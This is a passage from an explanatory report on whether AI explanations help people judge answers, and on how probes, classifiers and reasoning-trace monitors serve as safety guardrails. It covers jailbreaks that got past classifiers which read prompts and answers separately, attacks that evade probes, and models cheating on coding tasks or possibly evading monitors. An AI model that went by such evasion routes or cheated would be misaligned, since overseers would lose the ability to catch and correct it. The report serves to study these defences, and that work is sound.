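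Measuring behaviour with a single number can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's advice was right 75% of the time. The rate of appropriate reliance was 61.8% with the advice alone and 63.9% with explanations. But people could also raise that rate by accepting more of the advice without judging it any better, and someone who accepted all of it would score 75%. Researchers therefore need to measure both the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. An explanation that raises both shares equally makes people accept more advice but doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

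### Explanations and sources on factual questions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured both figures for ordinary factual questions. Its "explanations" are the supporting details a chatbot gives for its answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it.

In the first study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person had three questions to answer, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in 9 of those. Participants were at least as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as when they accepted a right one (5.97).

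The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their comments while working suggested that the explanation, any inconsistencies in it, and links to sources affected how much they relied on a response.

Kim and colleagues tested these features in an experiment with 308 adults in the United States, and published their analysis plan before collecting the data. Each participant answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had chosen the right one. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and came with or without three links. Every participant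 saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but nobody told the participants this. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

The table shows how often participants accepted Theta's answers. The last column averages their accuracy over the cases where Theta was right and where it was wrong.

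| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Participants' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

An explanation on its own raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points, multiplying the odds of acceptance by about 1.8, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost 5 points. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which cancelled most of the benefit.

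People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions with surprising answers, so the wrong option usually sounded more likely. The percentages would probably be quite different for everyday questions, so the comparisons between rows are more informative.

When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation also raised participants' confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. It reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

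Of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants still accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent, so some readers do notice contradictions. However, the researchers had not planned the inconsistencies, and there were only three, so some other feature of those questions may account for part of the difference.

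### Reasoning traces on questions that users can't answer

Theta's explanations were short paragraphs. Reasoning traces are longer and might help more, because they show the steps a reader would need to check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

The participants were high-school graduates. The aim was to find people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for engineering colleges. They judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of their base pay.

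The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the reasoning instead. The fourth saw an explanation that a second model had written afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. The fifth saw an explanation, also written afterwards, that argued both for and against the answer.

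Palod and colleagues report each group's precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, R, is the share of right answers that the group accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the share of wrong answers that the group accepted:

wrong answers accepted = R × (1 − P) / P

The group that saw the trace had a recall of 76.0% and a precision of 57.9%. For every 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, participants therefore accepted 76 of the right answers. Those 76 made up 57.9% of everything they accepted, so they accepted about 131 answers, of which 55 were wrong. The same calculation for each group gives the following figures.

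| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Gap (points) | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61 | 53 | 8 | 54 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65 | 52 | 13 | 56 |
| Answer and full trace | 76 | 55 | 21 | 60 |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 75 | 58 | 17 | 58 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 21 | 60 |

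Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that people accepted 54.2% of wrong answers with the answer alone and 54.0% with the trace, which would mean the trace did not raise acceptance of wrong answers. People who read the trace also made as many correct judgements as people who read both sides. The figures for the one-sided explanation support the conclusion somewhat better, though it also raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones.

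The paper's measure of "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, and was 41.9% in the group that saw the trace. Yet the introduction says traces significantly increased false trust.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each rate rests on about 100 judgements by 25 people, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for the difference between two groups. The true error is probably larger, because judgements by the same person are not independent. The 6-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers with the trace is more likely to be real, but the main text reports no significance tests for either change.

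Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, though a different model had written them after the fact, and for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). A button that asks users whether an explanation was helpful would therefore be a poor measure of whether it had helped them judge the answer, and might even reward the wrong explanations.

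### An experiment in which explanations clearly helped

After their first puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues got a much more encouraging result from an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. These questions give a short argument in words and ask the reader to reason about it. The researchers divided 80 science and engineering students into four groups of 20 and gave each student ten questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, of which six were right and four were wrong.

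The explanations made students more likely to accept the model's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Students who saw only the answers got 48.5% of the questions right. Those who also saw the model's explanations got 72.5%, which was better than the model's own 60%. They accepted 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for students without explanations. When the model was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other group, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

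Cohen and colleagues had run a similar comparison with 100 students and the visual puzzles, and found no such benefit from explanations. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but no group that saw additional information did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. Students who read explanations by a language model corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not significant.

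Perhaps explanations help when the reader can check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. For a puzzle made of shapes, the reader has to turn the words back into a picture, which Cohen and colleagues suggest is an extra burden. On one of Kim and colleagues' factual questions, a reader who doesn't know the population of Brazil can't tell whether the figure in the explanation is right. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, trace this idea to earlier work by Fok and Weld and add that people check only when the effort is low enough.

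Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment relied less on wrong answers when an explanation contradicted itself or came with links, the two situations in which they had something to check.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that explanations help when readers can check them. Cohen and colleagues gave a third group of students human experts' explanations of the LSAT answers. Readers should have been able to check these too, but accuracy in that group was only 55.5%. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they did not know how to solve a problem were 46.7% accurate with the answer alone and 58.9% accurate with the trace. Those who said they knew the answer were 80.0% accurate with the answer alone and 63.6% accurate with the trace. The people best able to check the trace therefore did not benefit most, although these subgroups are small, and people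 who couldn't solve a problem may still have been able to spot a bad step, because following a solution takes less skill than finding one.

It therefore remains a hypothesis that explanations help more when readers can check them. Cohen and colleagues point out that their two tasks also differed in the model, the explanations and the probabilities attached to the answers, so comparing the tasks can't isolate the cause. A proper test would keep the questions, answers and explanations the same and change only whether readers can check them. Kim and colleagues came close to this by adding links to an explanation, which lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9% and left acceptance of right answers almost unchanged. This fits the hypothesis, but the effect is modest, possibly because most participants never opened a link.

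### Flaws that readers miss

Being able to check an explanation helps people little if they overlook the error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one reasoning chain each and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. Each chain described a picture and a short scenario, then judged someone's conduct acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some chains intact and altered others by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

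Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the intact chains, so the 39.4% includes some guesswork. Missing steps matter because they are common. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six AI models and found that between 56% and 68% of the chains left out something important. Asking a second model to check may not help enough, since the same six models found only 30% to 68% of the missing steps.

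People trusted the system less only when they noticed a flaw. Those who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7 on average, whereas those who missed it averaged 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact chains.

Tone also affected how often participants reported errors. Park and colleagues changed a few words in each chain to make it sound hesitant ("might", "possibly"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). With the hesitant wording, 50.4% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% with the neutral wording and 40.5% with the confident wording. Reported trust was 2.70 for both the neutral and confident versions, so a company that only surveyed its users about trust would have missed the drop in reported errors between them. These detection rates seem to include the intact chains, because they are too low to be averages for the flawed chains alone. Part of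 the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

The study's setting is unusual because moral judgements have no answer key, and readers may think a missing step is too obvious to state. Asking people whether there is an error also prompts them to look for one, so they may well miss more errors in ordinary use, where nobody asks.

Long, detailed explanations may have a similar effect to confident ones. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer longer explanations, and suggest that models learn to write them from training on human preferences. One of their 16 interviewees said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they see its default explanations. But length is not always harmful, since the full traces in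 Palod and colleagues' experiment seem to have served readers at least as well as the summaries.

Another possibility is to lay the reasoning out more clearly. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) had a model divide its work into self-contained steps, each labelled with its goal and premises. An interface showed users which steps depended on which and let them correct one at a time. Users rated this format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary reasoning trace.

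Ratings like these should be paired with a test of performance. Lim and colleagues compared six formats for a model's reasoning traces with 50 participants, and planted a single error in some of the traces. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step traces. With the formats they preferred, they more often reported errors in correct traces, and they often trusted the reasoning highly but were less willing to check it.

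### Sources, opposing arguments and stated uncertainty

Of the remedies researchers have tried, links to sources have the strongest evidence behind them, but checking them takes time and many people don't do it. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants spent 0.89 minutes on a question without links and 1.39 minutes with them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. Participants spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. When Theta was wrong, they reached the right answer in 37.0% of the cases where they had clicked and 24.2% of those where they hadn't, so most answers were wrong even after a click. The links may not account for the whole difference, because the people who clicked may have been more careful.

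Links can also reassure people who never open them. Participants told Kim and colleagues that answers with sources seemed more credible, and when a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised confidence from 4.92 to 5.43. The researchers had checked that every source was real and relevant, but ordinary products don't guarantee this. A link to an irrelevant page could reassure users just as much without helping them find the mistake.

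A system could instead tell users what is wrong with a response. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of responses to a question, one good and one deliberately weak, and asked which they trusted more. They then showed the same pair with truthful notes, which might warn that a response had no traceable origin or covered only one aspect of the topic. Workers chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

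That is a large improvement, but workers still failed to choose the better response in 135 comparisons, even though a note described the other one's weakness. Some preferred a weak response because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some said that sources don't matter for questions of opinion. The study recorded which response workers said they trusted, but not what they did with it. It also had only 21 workers, six of whom made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The bigger obstacle is that a real product would have to detect a weakness before it could warn users, whereas Łajewska and Balog knew which responses were weak because they had made them so.

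A system can give arguments for and against an answer without knowing whether the answer is right. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, these two-sided arguments led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 47%, though the sample was too small to be sure of the improvement. They also take longer to read than a single argument and can lead people to reject right answers. Compared with the full trace, they lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about 8 percentage points.

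Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. The two formats tied in the experiment because half of the answers were wrong. If 900 of a model's 1,000 answers were right, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, readers of the two-sided arguments would accept about 8 fewer wrong answers than readers of the trace but reject about 75 more right ones. That might be worthwhile in a hospital if each rejection only means that somebody checks again, but it probably isn't for a recruiter with 200 applications.

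These results may not carry over to more reliable models. Palod and colleagues and Kim and colleagues made the AI wrong half the time, and Cohen and colleagues made it wrong on 40% of the questions in their comparisons of different kinds of help, so that there would be enough errors to study. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, while readers of the trace would be right only about 73% of the time at the rates above. People would presumably accept more answers from a model they had found reliable, which would raise their accuracy, but they might also become worse at catching the remaining errors. None of these experiments shows how large either effect would be.

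A stated level of uncertainty might help users of a fairly reliable model by showing which few answers they should check. Cohen and colleagues tested this by showing some students the probability that the AI assigned to each option. On the visual puzzles, these students corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, the highest rate of any group, although the difference from the other groups could have been due to chance. On the LSAT questions, students who saw the AI's probabilities got 47.0% right, slightly fewer than those who saw only its answers.

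For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the AI's answer were used whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second, and the student's answer were kept otherwise. This rule would have given 69.5% accuracy, better than either the students or the AI. The calculation used answers the students had already given, so nobody has yet tested the rule on new people. The rule also depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and a rule like this would have accepted them without anyone checking.

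## How do explanations inform safety guardrails?

A safety team can't read an explanation for each of a million requests to a language model, so it relies on guardrails to decide which requests to stop. Explanations can help the team design a guardrail by showing what causes a failure and therefore what to detect. A guardrail can also use explanations while the model is running, by checking the model's activations or reasoning trace and acting on the result.

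An explanation used in designing guardrails may concern the model's internals, as with the toxic persona feature, or an existing guardrail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the second kind. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An older system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and testers got past it with exchanges in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own. Once the researchers understood this, they switched to a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt.

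Testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found two in 226,000 attempts on the new system, about half the rate, although two is a very small number to base a rate on.

### How a probe works

Suppose the hiring company's safety team wants to catch résumés that contain hidden instructions to the AI screener. To train a probe, the team first collects labelled examples, say 300 résumés with such instructions and 5,000 without. Real examples of a rare fault may be much scarcer. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that with only one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones generally works better than using equal numbers of each.

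The team then runs every résumé through the screening model and records the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. Each token gives a long list of numbers, x. Training finds a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for résumés with hidden instructions and low for the others. For a new résumé of n tokens, the probe computes

score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

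where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the part in brackets comes to 2.2, the score is 0.90.

Next, the team chooses a threshold using examples held out from training. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe flags this résumé. Finally, the guardrail takes the action the team has set for flagged files, such as holding the file for a person to review or sending it to a slower, more careful check.

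The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold by giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on legitimate questions about computer security. These weights are a judgement, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

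Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model has already computed its activations, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized public model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a hiring company with no access to the activations would have to ask the provider for a probe.

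### Probes in commercial products

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the averaging probe in the formula above, the improved probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they asked to classify the same prompts. "Jailbreaks" are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

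| Test prompts | Kind of error | Averaging probe (%) | Selected probe (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | False alarm | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Legitimate security questions | False alarm | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Very long coding prompts | False alarm | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks | Miss | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Miss | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
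| Attacks spread over a conversation | Miss | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks that another model reworded | Miss | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a very long prompt because the harmless text diluted the signal. If ten suspicious tokens score 8 each and all the others score −2, the average is 3 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −1.9 in one of 1,000. The long prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Using the highest single token score would be simpler, but in a prompt of a million tokens, some harmless token is likely to score high by chance. One probe of that type wrongly flagged 82% of the long coding prompts.

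Across all the tests, with errors weighted as above, the selected probe had an error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. A cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and sends about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who keep adapting, and the last row of the table supports this.

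Anthropic uses a probe in a similar cascade. It reported in 2025 that reusing a model's activations could match the accuracy of a separate classifier with a fraction of the computation. In the newer system, a probe continuously scores the whole exchange while Claude writes its answer. The probe is hard to train because each example has one label for the entire exchange, and an answer that ends harmfully may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest, so that it did not learn to flag harmless openings. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score would not stop an answer.

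The researchers tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the real conversations in a public collection. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier that Anthropic had built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did.

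In the full system, the Haiku-based classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe escalates, and the final decision combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about one fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier that read prompts and answers together. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computing power needed, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers.

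Anthropic also contrasts the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for that first generation, but little of that difference is due to the probe, which saved computing power without reducing refusals. In the paper's side-by-side comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and a cascade without a probe refused 0.036%.

Its effect on security is harder to measure. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They would have found three or four at the oldest system's rate, so luck could explain the difference. Such a programme can also miss vulnerabilities. No participant found a jailbreak that worked on every question against the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

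### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Imagine a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It gives 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

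share of alarms that are right = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)) = 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change this. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about 0.009% of harmless requests, less than a hundredth of its present rate. Even at Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%, a million requests would produce 500 alarms, and at most 100 of them could be correct in this example.

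If the guardrail refused everything it flagged, it would turn away 111 innocent users for every harmful request it stopped. A second check on the flagged requests helps a great deal. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so almost half of the remaining alarms are correct. The second check has to process only about 1% of the traffic.

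This calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Harmless requests that reach the second check have already looked harmful to the first, so the second might wrongly flag 10% of them instead of 1%. That would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and only 7.5% of alarms would be right. Two checks therefore work better together when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This helps to explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

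People must still review some of the remaining cases. At two minutes each, 10,089 alarms would take 336 hours and 181 would take six. If the reviewer receives only a score of 0.93, they have to read the whole request, which may be as long as a book. If the guardrail also shows where in the text the score rose and which rule the request seems to break, the reviewer has a specific claim to confirm or dismiss. Reasons also help the team see patterns. If 400 false alarms come from nursing students asking about overdoses, the team can add such questions to the training data. The reasons should be short and checkable, because the experiments with users showed that a fluent explanation can make people accept a wrong answer, and it might also lead a reviewer to confirm a false alarm.

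The false-alarm rate can also change after the team sets it. Updating a model changes its activations, but the probe and its threshold stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested 16 updates to public models, starting from thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151,000 false alarms in the example above.

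AUROC, a common measure of a detector's quality, did not reveal the problem, as it never changed by more than 0.0058. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and therefore AUROC, stays the same, but many more harmless prompts cross the threshold. More generally, a detector that ranks cases well may still be a poor basis for action. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites research in which acting on a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could lower the success rate.

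A simple repair is for the team to keep a stock of harmless prompts, score them again after each update and move the threshold until the guardrail flags 1% of them. This restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first round. But the team must control who can add to the stock, because tampering with 1% of it made the reset guardrail miss nearly all harmful prompts.

### Monitoring the reasoning trace

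A trace monitor reads a model's words instead of its activations. The monitor is usually a second language model, given the task, the trace and instructions on what to look for, such as a plan to cheat or deceive the user. It returns a verdict and can quote the sentence behind it. If it flags a problem, the guardrail blocks the action or passes the case to a person. OpenAI used GPT-4o with a simple prompt to monitor a more advanced reasoning model during training, and found it effective at flagging traces in which the model cheated on coding tasks.

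OpenAI later set up a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of the agents' work in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation set off the most serious kind. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is a fairly weak test because employees report only what they notice, and the most important cases may be ones that both employees and the monitor missed.

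A monitor can only find what the reasoning trace contains in readable form. In October 2025, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed two measures of this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, each scored from 0 to 4. **Legibility** is whether a human can read and follow the reasoning in the trace. **Coverage** is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the model's final output.

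One of their examples is a question in English about the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace that only mentions computing the square root of 25 scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from.

Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces according to written instructions. They first tested this method on traces they had deliberately spoiled by encoding the text or deleting steps, and the scores fell as they should. Then they scored traces from five models on hard benchmark questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, keeping only correct answers to difficult questions. They excluded easy questions because a model may not need its trace to answer them, whereas it probably can't answer a hard one without writing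 its reasoning down. They excluded wrong answers because including them would have mixed up a model's transparency with its ability. The table gives the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

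When legibility lapsed, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese or left out most of a calculation, and Qwen3 seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess. Small differences between models' legibility scores mean little, since Qwen3's fell to 93.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring.

These scores are encouraging for the models of 2025, but they come from the conditions most favourable to monitoring. A guardrail has to detect misconduct, and much misconduct takes less reasoning than an olympiad problem, so a model might manage it without writing down the incriminating part. Emmons and colleagues say their measures describe how models behave by default and can't replace tests on models that try to evade a monitor. The measures also don't show that a trace is faithful. The neutral-sounding reasoning that Karvonen and Marks found beside biased hiring decisions could probably score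 well on both measures. Emmons and colleagues also advise against using the scores as a training target, since training can make traces less informative.

### Does a guardrail need an explanation that people can read?

A trace monitor's output can at least include quotations that a person can read, whereas a probe outputs a number computed from thousands of weights that mean nothing individually. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a more readable kind of probe would also be a better detector.

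The researchers compared two ways to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small public model. One was an ordinary linear probe, which puts a weight on every number in the activations. The other first used a sparse autoencoder, as in the persona study, to translate the activations into features, and based its decision on one or a few of them. This lets a person see roughly what the probe relies on. The researchers hoped that a probe using so few features would be less affected by accidental quirks of its training examples and work better on unfamiliar attacks.

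They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an offensive text in capital letters. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of this gap.

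An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves. This suggests that translating them into features loses some of the information about harmful intent.

The features were more useful in designing the test. From them, Smith and colleagues learned that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe might have learned to detect brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe and made the result slightly unfair to the autoencoder. They concede that, given more time, they could plausibly have found the flaws without features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had shown that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well.

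Marks, one of the researchers behind the audit for hidden objectives, objected that even a perfect set of features might not produce a better classifier. He therefore considers the result weak evidence of whether the features are good explanations. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the list of features and rule out those that should be irrelevant. He also argues that an ordinary probe is not an interpretability method if people use it only to classify, because nobody learns anything from the direction it finds.

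Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in the answer, argues that such evaluations have mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data, so they may underestimate how useful autoencoders are in practice. This objection is weaker for this study because it deliberately used unfamiliar test prompts.

Marks's point seems right. Inspecting features can help a safety team find out what its guardrail has learned, but the guardrail may work better without them. If the team has measured its detector's errors, a score that nobody can interpret may be enough.

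A probe's score is not enough explanation for a blocked user. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions. If a guardrail blocked a student who asked how hackers exploited a flaw in a famous data breach, the student could not learn from a score of 0.93 what was wrong with the question or how to get an answer. A reason written by a second language model would reflect that model's assessment of the request and might have nothing to do with why the probe fired. It would be more honest for the company to say that an automated check classified the question as a request to attack a computer system, and to offer a human review.

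An auditor needs different information, most of which doesn't require a readable probe. They would want to know who chose the threshold and how they weighed misses against false alarms, when the team last checked it against an updated model, and how often reviewers overturned the guardrail's decisions. They would also want false-alarm rates for different groups of users. If the guardrail wrongly blocked people who write in a second language twice as often as others, the auditor would ask why, and a score alone couldn't explain the difference. This information is even more important where financial supervisors consider accepting guardrails as a partial substitute for explaining the model.

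## What do regulators need explained, and what does the law require?

Most laws on AI require the kind of records that an auditor of a guardrail would want, not an account of what happens inside a model. These laws concern decisions about particular people, the fitness of systems for particular uses, and the risks of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build on.

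The table lists the main EU duties and one from the United States. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data, and the AI Act is its law on AI. Under the AI Act, the provider is the body that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the body that uses it under its own authority. In the hiring example, the maker of the screening tool is the provider and the company that rejected the candidate is the deployer.

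| Subject | Rule | Who owes it to whom | What it must cover | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decision about a person | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation in charge of the data, to the person | The logic of an automated decision and its consequences | 25 May 2018 |
| A decision about a person | AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, to the person | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, on paper |
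| A refusal of credit | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender, to the applicant | The specific principal reasons | The 1970s |
| A high-risk system | AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, to the deployer | Capabilities, limits and how to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
| A general-purpose model | AI Act, Article 53 | Provider, to authorities on request and to firms that build on the model | Training, testing, capabilities and limits | 2 August 2025 |
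| A model with systemic risk | AI Act, Article 55 | Provider, to the EU's AI Office | Evaluations, risks, safeguards and serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |

None of these rules expressly obliges anybody to describe a language model's internal computations.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

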